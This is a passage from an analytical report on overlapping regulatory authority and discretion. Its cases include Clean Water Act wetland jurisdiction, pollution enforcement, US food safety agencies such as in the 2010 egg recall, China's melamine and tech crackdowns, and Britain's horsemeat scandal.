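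Dodd-Frank added a council to coordinate the financial agencies. In *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, Camacho and Glicksman (2021) object that the council could not dictate to the existing bank supervisors, so it added another layer without stopping banks from choosing a lenient supervisor. They acknowledge that giving every bank several full supervisors would have meant more duplicated work and more conflicting demands, drawbacks that those most worried about arbitrage might have accepted.

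## How have shared authority and vague terms worked in environmental law?

A landowner cannot move a wetland to get a different regulator, so environmental law leaves less room for arbitrage than banking law, which lets a bank change its supervisor. Most of the evidence therefore concerns consistency. The best-known dispute is about the phrase "waters of the United States", which determines whether someone needs a federal permit to fill in a marsh or build across a stream.

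### A phrase that two agencies had to define

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "navigable waters" and defines them as "waters of the United States, including the territorial seas". As the Congressional Research Service's *Waters of the United States (WOTUS)* (2025) explains, the Act does not define that phrase further. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which administer the Act together, have had to define the phrase in regulations.

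Congress seems to have wanted wide coverage. In 1972 negotiators from both houses wrote that "navigable waters" should receive "the broadest possible constitutional interpretation". Their statement is weaker evidence that they left the boundary unclear on purpose, since they may not have foreseen how hard it would be to determine.

The Corps handles most applications. A developer can ask it for an approved jurisdictional determination, which is a binding decision, valid for five years, on whether the Act covers a site. If it does, the developer needs a permit. The two agencies estimate that a permit costs $5,000 to $39,000. A developer who wrongly assumes the Act doesn't cover a site and builds without asking may have to pay a fine and restore the land. Microsoft's president told Congress that these permits were the "number 1 challenge" in building data centres.

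The EPA can block a permit that the Corps is willing to grant, and a 1979 opinion by the Attorney General gave the EPA the final say on which waters the Act covers. States also have a veto, because a project that discharges into these waters needs the state's certification that it will meet water quality requirements. The EPA (2026) announced a final rule on 2 December to return certification to "its proper statutory purpose, protecting water quality". It also promised to "unleash energy and economic growth", so it presumably wants to give states fewer grounds for refusing.

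### From Rapanos to Sackett

The two agencies wrote their main definitions in 1986 and 1988. The Corps usually treated a pond or wetland as covered if migratory birds used it, until the Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2001.

The Court returned to the subject in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), which concerned wetlands near ditches and drains that emptied into navigable waters. No opinion won a majority. Justice Scalia, writing for four justices, would have covered only "relatively permanent" waters and wetlands with a "continuous surface connection" to them. Justice Kennedy, writing alone, would have covered any wetland with a "significant nexus" to navigable water, meaning that it significantly affected that water's chemical, physical and biological condition. Officials would have to apply Kennedy's standard case by case, while Scalia's test was somewhat closer to a rule.

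The agencies decided that passing either test was enough. They later admitted that their guidance did not give staff what they needed to make predictable, consistent decisions. Three successive administrations then tried to write a better definition.

| Definition | When it applied | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 and 1988 regulations, with *Rapanos* guidance | Until 2020 (only in some states from 2015 to 2019), and from 2021 to 2023 | Waters that pass either *Rapanos* test |
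| Obama administration's rule | 2015 to 2019, in some states | Critics disagreed over whether it was too broad or too narrow |
| First Trump administration's rule | June 2020 to August 2021 | Narrower than either of the above |
| Biden administration's rule | From March 2023, in some states | Between the Obama and Trump rules |

Courts caused much of this disorder. Some judges suspended the Obama and Biden rules in particular states, and a judge in Arizona struck down the first Trump administration's rule for the whole country.

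In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court chose between the two *Rapanos* tests, rejecting "significant nexus" and adopting Scalia's. A wetland now falls under the Clean Water Act only if its surface connection to a covered water leaves "no clear demarcation" between the two. The Sacketts had started to build a house near Priest Lake in Idaho when the EPA ordered them to restore the site and threatened penalties of more than $40,000 a day. The Court ruled in their favour more than 15 years later.

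This did not settle how long a stream must flow each year to be "relatively permanent". In November 2025 the agencies proposed to cover waters that flow all year or "at least during the wet season". They also asked about fixed minimums such as 30, 90 or 270 days, which would be rules in the strict sense. They received about 220,000 comments, and the "wet season" test caused considerable confusion, according to Pierce Atwood's *EPA Proposes to Further Scale Back Federal Jurisdiction Over WOTUS*. In September 2026 the agencies issued a supplementary proposal with a narrower option based on whether a water is "perennial" (EPA, *Updated Definition of "Waters of the United States"*).

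Comments closed on 9 October 2026, and the agencies are still working on the final rule. According to the EPA's *Definition of "Waters of the United States"*, the Biden rule, amended to fit *Sackett*, currently applies in 24 states, and the 1980s regulations, interpreted in line with *Sackett*, apply in the other 26. Judges have not had to defer to the agencies' reading of the Act since 2024, so a court could strike down the next definition too. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would write a version of *Sackett* into the Act.

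More precise wording is therefore only a partial remedy, because a developer who understands the current definition may still not know whether it will apply when the project is ready to build.

### Do the Corps's districts agree?

The EPA and the Corps issue their definitions jointly, so a landowner does not usually face a different definition from each. But the Corps works through district offices, which have interpreted the same text differently.

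The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared how Army Corps of Engineers districts decided which wetlands to regulate in *Waters and Wetlands* (2004). One district generally regulated wetlands within 200 feet of other covered waters, while others used no fixed distance. Some regulated every wetland in the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, while others ignored floodplains. GAO recommended that the Corps survey its districts, determine which differences needed resolving and require each district to publish its practices.

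A second report, GAO's *Waters and Wetlands* (2005), found that five districts generally used similar processes and data sources. This is compatible with the first report's finding, because officials can consult the same maps and still disagree about how close a wetland must be to a river. The second report also found that districts generally did not record their reasons when they decided that the Act did not apply, which makes it hard to check whether they treated similar sites alike. In 2007 the EPA and the Corps agreed on what districts should document for certain isolated waters and how the two agencies would settle disagreements.

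However, GAO compared practices and did not test whether two districts would reach different decisions about the same wetland. A study of actual decisions provided better evidence on that question.

### A model trained on 150,000 decisions

*Machine Learning Predicts Which Rivers, Streams, and Wetlands the Clean Water Act Regulates* (2024), by Greenhill, Druckenmiller and colleagues, used about 150,000 of the Corps's determinations from August 2015 to May 2022 to train and test a model. The model predicted each determination from 34 layers of data, including aerial photographs, soil, climate and elevation, along with the definition in force and the Corps district. It correctly predicted 79% of the determinations held out for testing, 14 percentage points more than always guessing the more common answer would have.

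The decisions changed sharply at the boundaries between Corps districts. Soil and rainfall rarely change so abruptly at an administrative line, so the most likely explanation is that the offices apply the law differently. Greenhill and colleagues asked policymakers why and got no single clear answer, although some districts have local supplements to the Corps's handbook. The researchers map the differences but don't estimate their size, so it is unclear whether they are larger than the gap between state and federal bank supervisors.

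A site's distance from the district office may also affect whether it is found to be covered. Corps engineers are less likely to visit distant sites, and they found 46% of the sites they visited to be covered, compared with 26% of those they assessed from their desks. On a visit they can find things that maps don't show, such as a drainage channel hidden under trees. But they also choose to visit the more complex cases, and they made fewer visits during the pandemic, when the narrow 2020 definition was in force. The 20-point gap therefore overstates the effect of visiting.

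Greenhill and colleagues then applied the model to about 4 million points across the country to estimate how much each definition protects. They concluded that the 2020 rule removed protection from 690,000 miles of streams and 35 million acres of wetlands. Greenhill and two co-authors have since revised these estimates considerably in *Deep Learning Projects Jurisdiction of New and Proposed Clean Water Act Regulation* (2026), which also covers *Sackett*.

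| Definition | Wetlands protected, 2024 estimate | Wetlands protected, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Either *Rapanos* test | Over half | 41% |
| 2020 rule | About a quarter | About 35% |
| *Sackett* | Not estimated | 28% |

The 35% follows from the finding that *Sackett* removed protection from a fifth of the wetlands that the 2020 rule had covered. The estimated effect of the 2020 rule on wetlands has therefore fallen from 24 percentage points to about 6.

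Part of the reason is that the researchers changed how they count. If 100 wetlands each have a 60% chance of protection, the 2024 method counts all 100 as protected, and the 2026 method counts 60. If a new definition lowers each chance to 40%, the first count drops to zero and the second to 40. The older method therefore exaggerates the effect of a change in the rules. Even by the newer method, *Sackett* cut the protected share of total stream length from 46% under *Rapanos* to 25%, a loss of about 700,000 miles.

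Greenhill, Walker and Shapiro (2026) also tested how well people could have predicted *Sackett*'s effects from the opinion alone. They took determinations made under the 2020 rule and marked wetlands as not covered if artificial structures or natural features cut them off from other waters, because *Sackett* excludes such wetlands. A model trained on these altered determinations estimated that the Act would cover 13.4% of the contiguous United States, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on the Corps's actual decisions after *Sackett*.

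Predicting individual sites was much harder. Given one covered and one uncovered site, the model trained on altered decisions would rank them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adam Gold (2024), in *How Wet Must a Wetland Be to Have Federal Protections in Post-Sackett US?*, estimated that *Sackett* would remove protection from between 19% and 91% of non-tidal wetlands, depending on how much of the year a wetland has to be under water to qualify. An agency could have estimated the total fairly well from the text, but a landowner could not have been confident about a particular plot. In Calfee and Craswell's model, the landowner's kind of uncertainty is what makes firms take too much or too little care.

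Although landowners cannot move their wetlands, they can choose when to request a determination. A determination lasts five years, so they benefit from requesting one while a narrow definition applies. The 2020 rule lasted about 14 months, and the 2024 dataset contains 61,582 determinations made under it. That is roughly 4,300 a month, compared with about 1,300 a month under the other definitions. Some developers may have hurried to use the 2020 rule's narrow definition, which would be regulatory arbitrage over time. But the Corps may also have started recording small features separately, which would raise the count without any change in developers' behaviour.

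### State and federal enforcement

The federal government still issues most wetland permits, but states do most of the policing of pollution from factories, sewage works and large farms. Nearly all states have EPA-approved programmes, under which they issue permits, inspect sites and penalise violators. The EPA still writes national standards for each industry, and it can inspect sites and bring its own cases.

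State and federal officials both rely heavily on what facilities report about themselves, so both can easily miss a violation that a firm leaves out. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022) reports that inspections are required only once every two years for major facilities and every five for minor ones, and that many facilities are never inspected. The study used satellite images to look for livestock farms in Wisconsin that spread manure in winter, and found the practice common despite a presumptive ban.

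Maximum penalties can also differ greatly. Federal regulations let an approved state set its maximum as low as $5,000 a day for each violation, whereas the federal maximum was $68,445 from January 2025. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. States also differ in how willing they are to enforce the law. The EPA's inspector general reported in *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement* (2011) that state enforcement was inconsistent across the country and that the EPA did not reliably hold states with weak enforcement to account.

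A state's reputation for imposing fines seems to strongly affect whether companies comply with pollution rules. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, while warnings and other nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect. If that is right, mills in a state that rarely imposes fines have little reason to comply, even if the state often sends warnings.

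Katherine Grooms (2015), in *Enforcing the Clean Water Act*, studied what happened when states took over from the EPA. The overall violation rate hardly changed, but it fell sharply in states with a long history of corruption relative to other states. Officials in those states probably recorded fewer of the violations, though firms may instead have become cleaner. By contrast, the study of rotating bank examiners found no link between corruption and leniency. Federal examiners still made every other visit to those banks, which may have limited what a corrupt state official could hide.

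Federal backup is therefore most useful where a state is unwilling to enforce the law, but a firm may then face both state and federal enforcement for the same conduct. Harmon Industries, a manufacturer in Missouri, discovered that its workers had been dumping solvents behind the factory, and it reported this to the state. Missouri supervised the clean-up and agreed not to seek a penalty. The EPA thought this too lenient and sought more than $2 million under the federal hazardous waste law. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not override the state's settlement. Another appeals court allowed the EPA to bring a similar case in 2002, so whether a state settlement protected a firm from the EPA depended on where the firm was.

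If the EPA can reopen any settlement a state reaches, firms have less reason to report their own violations to the state. But if it never can, a lenient state can protect a local employer by quickly settling without a penalty.

Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, argue that lawmakers should decide how much overlap to allow for each function separately, such as setting standards or enforcing them. If a state and the EPA wrote conflicting discharge limits, a factory would have trouble complying with both. Two authorities enforcing the same limit cause fewer problems, provided they agree on when a settlement with one of them is final.

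### When overlap helps

Agencies with different purposes can also fill gaps in each other's laws. Aagaard examined six cases in which the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, had overlapping powers. The agencies had managed the overlap in ways that made regulation work better, whereas critics usually expect duplication or conflict. Aagaard found that overlap helped because some problems cut across legal fields and the agencies could bridge gaps between their statutes.

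An explosion at a chemical plant, for example, can kill both workers, whom OSHA protects, and neighbours, whom the EPA protects. In 1990 Congress told both agencies to write regulations to prevent chemical accidents. For the most dangerous processes, the EPA adopted requirements almost identical to OSHA's, so a plant can largely use one safety programme to satisfy both. This fits the finding by Kalmenovitz and colleagues that fragmentation costs firms less where agencies write rules jointly.

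Aagaard's six cases show that overlap can work well, but they cannot show how often it does. Overlap also does not always prevent gaps. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. Neither the EPA nor OSHA had included ammonium nitrate on its list of substances that required an accident-prevention programme.

### Who should choose which factories to inspect?

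The best evidence in favour of regulatory discretion comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. They also required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random, so officials could not target the factories they suspected most.

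The factories that received extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others. The researchers suspected that this was because the extra inspections were poorly targeted, rather than because inspections do little. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits officials chose themselves.

The experiment had changed both the number of inspections and who chose the targets. To separate the effects, the researchers built a model in which the regulator has some idea of how much each factory pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimated that half the factories would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

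The experiment is strong evidence that the extra random visits achieved little. The threefold difference also depends on the model, which assumes, among other things, that officials were trying to reduce pollution. Officials who took bribes or wanted to protect a local employer might use the same freedom to leave the worst factories alone. They could also suddenly crack down on a whole industry, as in China's pollution campaigns.

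Two factories that pollute equally should face the same penalty, but inspectors should not have to visit them equally often. An inspector with good reason to suspect one of them should visit it first. The officials in Gujarat were enforcing numerical pollution limits, so they mainly had discretion over where to look and what to do about violations. The results therefore support letting inspectors choose their targets much more than they support leaving the standard itself vague.

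## How has divided responsibility worked in food safety?

In the United States, different agencies regulate whole eggs and liquid eggs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the barns where hens lay. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), oversees plants that break the eggs and sell them in liquid, frozen or dried form. Frozen cheese pizza also comes under the FDA, while frozen pepperoni pizza comes largely under USDA.

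According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2005), the division of federal responsibility for food safety emerged piecemeal over many decades, usually in response to a particular health threat or economic crisis. Fifteen federal agencies now administer at least 30 food laws, although the FDA and USDA's inspection service handle most of the oversight.

### Two inspection systems

The figures below come from GAO's *Food Safety* (2025).

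| | FDA | USDA's inspection service |
|---|---|---|
| Foods | Nearly 80% of the food supply, including produce, dairy and most seafood | Meat, poultry, catfish and egg products |
| Domestic sites | About 75,000 | About 7,100 |
| Inspection staff | 432, who also cover about 125,000 foreign sites | About 6,500 |
| Required frequency | Every three years for high-risk sites, every five for others | Every carcass at slaughter, and at least once a shift at processing plants |

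USDA has almost one inspector for each plant. The FDA has one for every 174 domestic sites, though states carry out some of its inspections under contract. Their food budgets are much closer, at a little over $1 billion a year each in recent years, but the FDA's has to cover about four times as much of the food supply.

The FDA has not met even its lighter inspection schedule. It missed its domestic targets between 2018 and 2023 and averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200.

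Differences in risk do not obviously justify the gap. Federal estimates based on past outbreaks attribute 64% of foodborne illnesses from one dangerous strain of *E. coli* to a group of vegetables that includes lettuce, and 21% to beef. Dairy products account for the largest share of *Listeria* illnesses, and chicken for the largest share of *Salmonella* illnesses. The FDA therefore inspects some of the riskiest foods least often. However, meat might cause more illness without daily inspection, and an inspector in a packing plant might not notice that lettuce had been irrigated with contaminated water.

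The agencies' powers also differ. In 2010 neither could order a company to recall eggs or meat, which Food Safety News' *Egg on Their Faces* (2010) criticized. But USDA could close a meat plant by withdrawing its inspectors, because the plant cannot operate without them. The FDA had no such power over farms it seldom visited. In 2011 Congress gave the FDA a general power to order food recalls.

### Fifty years of warnings

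The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Need To Reassess Food Inspection Roles Of Federal Organizations* (1970) that two or more organisations generally inspected the same food. Its *Food Safety and Quality* (1992) called for a single inspection system based on risk, and its *Food Safety* (1997) described a "complex maze" of often inconsistent requirements. Others had reached similar conclusions, and the National Academies' *Food Safety* lists 21 sets of proposals made between 1949 and 1997 for reorganising the system.

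GAO's *Oversight of Food Safety Activities* (2005) provides the clearest evidence of duplication. The USDA and the FDA were carrying out similar inspections at 1,451 plants that made foods regulated by each agency. A 2002 law allowed the FDA to authorise USDA inspectors, who were already at these plants, to do its work there, but the FDA had not done so. This duplication existed even though the agencies had 71 agreements to coordinate their work.

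GAO put food safety on its list of high-risk government activities in 2007 and recommended a national strategy in 2017. In January 2025 officials said they had no plans to write one. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) reports that the FDA still has not finished carrying out the food safety law Congress passed in 2011.

These reports show wasted visits and badly distributed effort, but they do not estimate how many people fall ill because two agencies share the work. USDA and the FDA's parent department disputed the criticism in 2005, telling GAO that they worked together effectively.

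Recent reorganisations have changed each agency internally without moving foods from one to the other. In October 2024 the FDA brought its food work into a single Human Foods Program. *FDA's Unified Human Foods Program and Other Modernization Efforts Go Into Effect*, by Califf, Jones and Rogers, describes this as part of the largest reorganisation in the agency's history. Food Safety Magazine reported that the programme's head, Jim Jones, resigned four months later over 89 dismissals there. In 2025 CBS News reported a draft plan to hand most routine food inspections to the states. The FDA denied that it was suspending inspections.

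In April 2026 USDA announced that its inspection service would move much of its administrative and technical support to a new centre in Iowa (text in RFD-TV's *USDA Announces Food Safety and Inspection Reorganization*, 2026). USDA's updates on its wider reorganisation include two court stay orders, from September and October 2026.

The FDA's latest plan, which was due to start on 1 October 2026, turns specialised field inspectors into generalists who cover several industries. Accounts differ on whether this includes food inspectors. NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* describes the plan as affecting inspectors of medical products and clinical trials, while Food Safety Tech says food inspectors will join the same pool. If they do, the FDA could more easily move staff where it needs them, but inspectors might know less about the particular foods they inspect, such as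 cheese.

### The 2010 egg recall

In August 2010 Wright County Egg, a producer in Iowa, recalled 380 million eggs that might have carried *Salmonella*. A second producer's recall brought the total to more than 500 million. Officials linked the eggs to more than 1,900 illnesses in 11 states.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012) reconstructed what each agency had known. Three of the four agencies were part of USDA. Its animal health service ran a laboratory that identified *Salmonella* strains, its marketing service graded eggs for quality, and its inspection service checked companies' storage temperatures.

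| Agency | What it knew before the recall | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Animal health service (USDA) | Barns had tested positive more than four months earlier | Warn others, if its confidentiality agreements had allowed it |
| Marketing service (USDA) | An inspector had seen rodents and deep manure in the barns two weeks earlier | Warn the FDA |
| Inspection service (USDA) | The company had broken storage temperature rules | Seize eggs or seek penalties |
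| FDA | It had never visited the barns | Inspect them and enforce its egg safety rule |

The inspector from USDA's marketing service was there to check the hens' welfare. The service also had graders at a packing plant seven days a week, according to Mundy and Tomson (2010), but the FDA said it never heard from USDA about dirt or mold there. A spokesman told Investigate Midwest that graders looked "strictly at the quality of the egg, not the safety" (*Cracks in the system*, 2013). More than 230 million of the recalled eggs were in cartons with USDA's grade mark.

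The marketing service's own terms did not clearly separate quality from safety. Graders certified the "condition" of eggs, which the service defined to include "fitness for human food". Officials treated the mark as a statement about quality, but a shopper could reasonably have taken it to cover safety too.

The inspection service also took a narrow view of its job, considering eggs in the shell to be the FDA's responsibility. A plan the two agencies wrote in 1999 had divided the work between them but did not provide for sharing their findings. In 2011 USDA's lawyers concluded that the inspection service could regulate laying barns next to packing plants, in coordination with the FDA. The officials who knew about the problems did not think that food safety in the barns was their job, so this was not quite the free-riding that theorists predict.

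The animal health service had a better reason for not reporting positive results. It feared that egg companies would send their samples elsewhere if only its laboratory had to report them. It was willing to report if every public and private laboratory had to do the same. The FDA's egg rule, which took effect for large producers in July 2010, required companies to test their barns but did not require them to tell the FDA the results.

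The Inspector General concluded that sharing this information might have limited the recall and the illnesses. That is plausible, but an early warning might not have seemed unusual. The marketing service's inspector said such conditions were common in laying barns, and 320 of the 387 samples the laboratory received over the following 14 months tested positive for the same type of *Salmonella*. The information would probably have been most useful around May, when people began falling ill, because it could have helped investigators find the source sooner. The FDA did not inspect the farms until August, when it found live mice in the laying houses (CIDRAP's *FDA reports show multiple biosecurity gaps at two egg farms*).

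USDA and the FDA signed new agreements in 2011, and USDA's marketing service began reporting contaminated eggs and dangerous conditions to the FDA through a shared website. The broadest agreement covered 13 USDA agencies but created no enforceable duties.

### Dividing cell-cultured meat in advance

The FDA and USDA settled their roles in regulating cell-cultured meat before any was on sale. Companies make this meat by growing animal cells in tanks. The FDA could claim authority over the cell growth and the USDA over the meat, and both wanted a role.

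Under a March 2019 agreement, the FDA oversees the collection and growth of the cells used to make cultured meat. The USDA takes over at "harvest", when the company removes the cells from the tank to process them as food. It then inspects the processing and approves the label. The agreement covers livestock and poultry, while the FDA alone handles most cultured seafood.

Responsibility for cultured meat passes from the FDA to USDA partway through production, so one product needs both agencies. GAO warned in 2020 that their agreement only partly followed good practice for cooperation between agencies. The agencies have still reached decisions under it. The FDA finished its first safety consultation, on chicken from Upside Foods, in November 2022. In June 2023, USDA cleared Upside Foods and Good Meat to sell cultured chicken. In 2025, Wildtype began selling cultured salmon after consulting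 only the FDA.

These products are too few to show whether the second agency causes much delay. Sales have also been tiny, so no outbreak has tested whether the agencies would share information better than they did over eggs. The more serious conflict has been with the states. At least seven, beginning with Florida and Alabama in 2024, have banned or suspended sales of cultured meat that federal regulators allow. The agreement between the two federal agencies did not address this conflict, and it cannot bind state legislatures.

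### Melamine in Chinese milk

China also divided food supervision by stage of production, and in 2008 one stage went largely unsupervised. The agriculture ministry supervised farms, the quality inspection administration factories, the industry and commerce administration shops, and the health ministry restaurants. A food and drug administration was supposed to coordinate them.

Most Chinese dairy farmers had only a few cows. They sold their milk to collecting stations, which sold it on to dairy companies. The stations were neither farms nor factories, and no authority was clearly responsible for them. Some dealers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, and the standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed.

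Melamine can cause kidney stones and kidney failure. China's health ministry counted about 294,000 affected infants, more than 50,000 of whom needed hospital treatment, and linked six deaths to the milk. In October 2008 the government made livestock authorities responsible for licensing and supervising the stations.

The gap explains how melamine got into the milk better than it explains why the formula stayed on sale. The quality inspection administration clearly had power over the factories of Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, but it had exempted Sanlu's products from routine inspection as a reward for past quality. Sanlu received complaints for months before telling the city government of Shijiazhuang at the beginning of August, and the city did not tell the province until September. Clearer boundaries between agencies would not have prevented the exemption or the delays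 in reporting.

In 2013 China put the supervision of factories, shops and restaurants under one food and drug administration, and in 2018 it folded that body into a general market regulator. Farms stayed with the agriculture ministry. Merging the main agencies evidently did not close every gap. In 2024 Chinese journalists reported that tanker lorries had carried cooking oil after industrial fuel without being cleaned in between. Transport, like milk collection, lay between the stages that food regulators watched most closely. Legislators responded in 2025 by requiring licences for the bulk road transport of certain liquid foods.

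### Horsemeat in British beef

Britain, by contrast, split up duties it had earlier combined. Until 2010 the Food Standards Agency handled food safety, labelling and composition. The government then moved policy on the composition and authenticity of food in England to the environment department, and nutrition policy to the health department. Local authorities continued to enforce the rules in all these areas.

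In January 2013 Irish officials announced that they had found horse DNA in beef products sold in supermarkets. The British agency then had companies test their beef, and 47 of 24,480 samples contained horse DNA. The environment department was responsible for mislabelled meat because it was an authenticity problem. But some horses might have been treated with phenylbutazone, a drug banned from meat for human consumption, so the meat could also have been a safety problem, which was the agency's responsibility.

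The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013) found that senior officials understood Britain's food agency to be in the lead, but some of the agency's own staff and outside bodies did not. Local authorities were still unsure whom to ask about certain subjects. The auditors also concluded that splitting responsibility had weakened intelligence sharing. Ireland's food authority, which covered both safety and authenticity, dealt mainly with the British agency, although it was now Britain's environment department that looked for food fraud.

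That is good evidence of confusion, but the split probably did not cause Britain to miss the fraud. British authorities had last tested for horsemeat in 2003, so the agency had gone about seven years without testing before it was split. Irish officials tested because wholesale beef had become more expensive while shop prices had not risen, and horsemeat had become cheaper. British officials could have noticed the same price changes with or without the split.

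Budget cuts make the effect of the split even harder to isolate. The number of food samples that official laboratories in England tested fell by about a quarter after 2009–10, partly because local authorities had less money. The number of public analysts, the scientists who check what food contains, fell from 40 to 29. A simple comparison of food fraud detection before and after 2010 would therefore combine the effects of the split and of reduced testing.

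The government kept the split. A later audit, summarised in IFST's *National Audit Office publishes report ‘Ensuring food safety and standards’*, still describes food safety as the agency's responsibility and composition as the environment department's.

### What have mergers achieved?

GAO's 2005 report examined seven countries that had consolidated food safety work: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their reforms were very different. Denmark put almost everything, including inspections, into one agency, while Germany set up a coordinating body and left its 16 states to oversee inspections.

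Officials in all seven countries thought the benefits exceeded, or would exceed, the costs. Officials, industry groups and consumer groups described fewer overlapping inspections, clearer responsibilities, and more consistent or timely enforcement. Dutch officials expected to cut administrative and management staff by 25%. Costs included new buildings and laboratory equipment, and some countries did less food safety work during the change.

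The officials had an interest in calling their own reforms a success, though the outside groups had less. More importantly, none of the seven countries had compared its new system's performance with the old one's. GAO returned to the subject in 2008 but did not evaluate how well the countries managed their systems, according to CIDRAP's *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons*.

Officials told GAO that too many other things affect illness rates for them to be a good measure of a merger's effects. Several countries reorganised after mad cow disease had damaged public confidence, and European Union members were adopting new food laws at about the same time. A fall in illness could have come from the new laws, from more careful companies or from the merger. The same problem arises in China, which also passed new food laws and ran enforcement campaigns after 2008.

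Better surveillance can make a successful reform look like a failure. American health officials estimate that 29 people get foodborne *Salmonella* for every case a laboratory confirms. If a merged agency confirmed one case in 20 instead of one in 30, recorded illness would rise by half even if the number of people falling ill stayed the same. A fairer test would compare similar regions that merged their agencies at different times and counted illness in the same way throughout.

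Ireland's discovery of horsemeat counts in favour of consolidation, because one authority could follow a suspicion about fraud without first deciding whether it was a safety matter. Canada's experience is a reason not to expect too much from it. Canada created a single food inspection agency in 1997, but public health remained with other federal and provincial bodies. After contaminated meat killed 22 people there in 2008, an official inquiry found confusion over who was leading the response.

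Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies solves coordination problems, because the same problems can reappear inside a larger organisation. The egg recall supports their view. USDA's laboratory, egg graders and food inspectors did not tell each other what they knew, even though they all worked for the same department. A merger would have helped only if it had also changed the laboratory's confidentiality rules and required the graders to report what they saw.

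## When does discretion turn into a sudden crackdown?

The freedom that helped Gujarat's inspectors find the worst polluters also lets an agency ignore a practice for years and then punish it heavily. This happened to Chinese technology companies between late 2020 and early 2022.

### The years of leniency

For most of the 2010s, China's leaders wanted internet companies to grow. In its annual reports from 2018 to 2020, the government called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to online platforms, and regulators followed it, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022). Alipay, the payment service of the online retailer Alibaba, operated in a legal grey area until the central bank wrote rules for such services in 2010.

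Regulators also tolerated conduct that existing law covered. In 2015 JD.com complained to the antitrust regulator that its rival Alibaba was making merchants choose between their platforms. Regulators dealt with such complaints under laws with low maximum fines, so companies paid and carried on. Alibaba and the social media company Tencent also made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust regulator. These deals involved a corporate structure that got round limits on foreign ownership, and no department wanted to regulate that structure for fear of seeming to approve it.

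### Ant, Alibaba, Meituan and Didi

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services but called itself a technology company. This helped it avoid financial regulation and raised its valuation. The securities regulator hurried Ant's share sale through because it would boost a new stock market in Shanghai. The central bank, which would bear the cost of rescuing troubled banks, had been working on stricter rules since 2018.

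On 24 October 2020, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly attacked Chinese financial regulation and accused state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality. A week later, the committee that coordinates the financial regulators decided that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of their joint loans with banks. Banks had been providing almost 98% of the money for Ant's loans. On 3 November, 48 hours before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which Fortune (2020) valued at $35 billion.

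The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) relied on existing listing rules, but the grounds it cited were the regulators' summons and a change in the regulatory environment. Regulators had created both only days earlier.

| Company | Authority | Action | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Suspended share sale, November 2020 | Listing rules from 2019 |
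| Alibaba | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Fine of 18.2 billion yuan, April 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008 |
| Meituan (food delivery) | SAMR | Fine of 3.4 billion yuan, October 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Fine of 8.0 billion yuan, July 2022 | Cybersecurity Law from 2017 and two data laws from late 2021 |

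SAMR, the antitrust authority, announced its investigation of Alibaba in a single sentence on 24 December 2020. Zhang said in an interview with Hendrix (*How China Regulates Tech*, 2024) that the company's shares then fell by more than 13%, wiping out over $100 billion. The fine was about $2.8 billion, and the shares rose when SAMR announced it. Most of the damage therefore came before SAMR had found any violation, and a successful appeal against the fine could not have undone it.

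Alibaba waived its right to comment, offer a defence or request a hearing, so SAMR could publish its decision four days after presenting its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Alibaba did not appeal. SAMR also sent it a letter of "administrative guidance" that covered matters outside the investigation, such as how the company handled complaints. The guidance was not legally binding, but Alibaba could not realistically ignore it. SAMR and other regulators then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their own conduct.

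Meituan had also forced merchants into exclusive deals, and SAMR fined it under the same law. The fine was 3% of its domestic sales, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet giant Meituan fined over 3.4b yuan for monopoly conduct* (2021), compared with 4% for Alibaba. Once enforcement began, SAMR treated the two companies fairly similarly. The larger inconsistency was over time, since Alibaba's practice drew little punishment from 2015 to 2020 and then a record fine in 2021.

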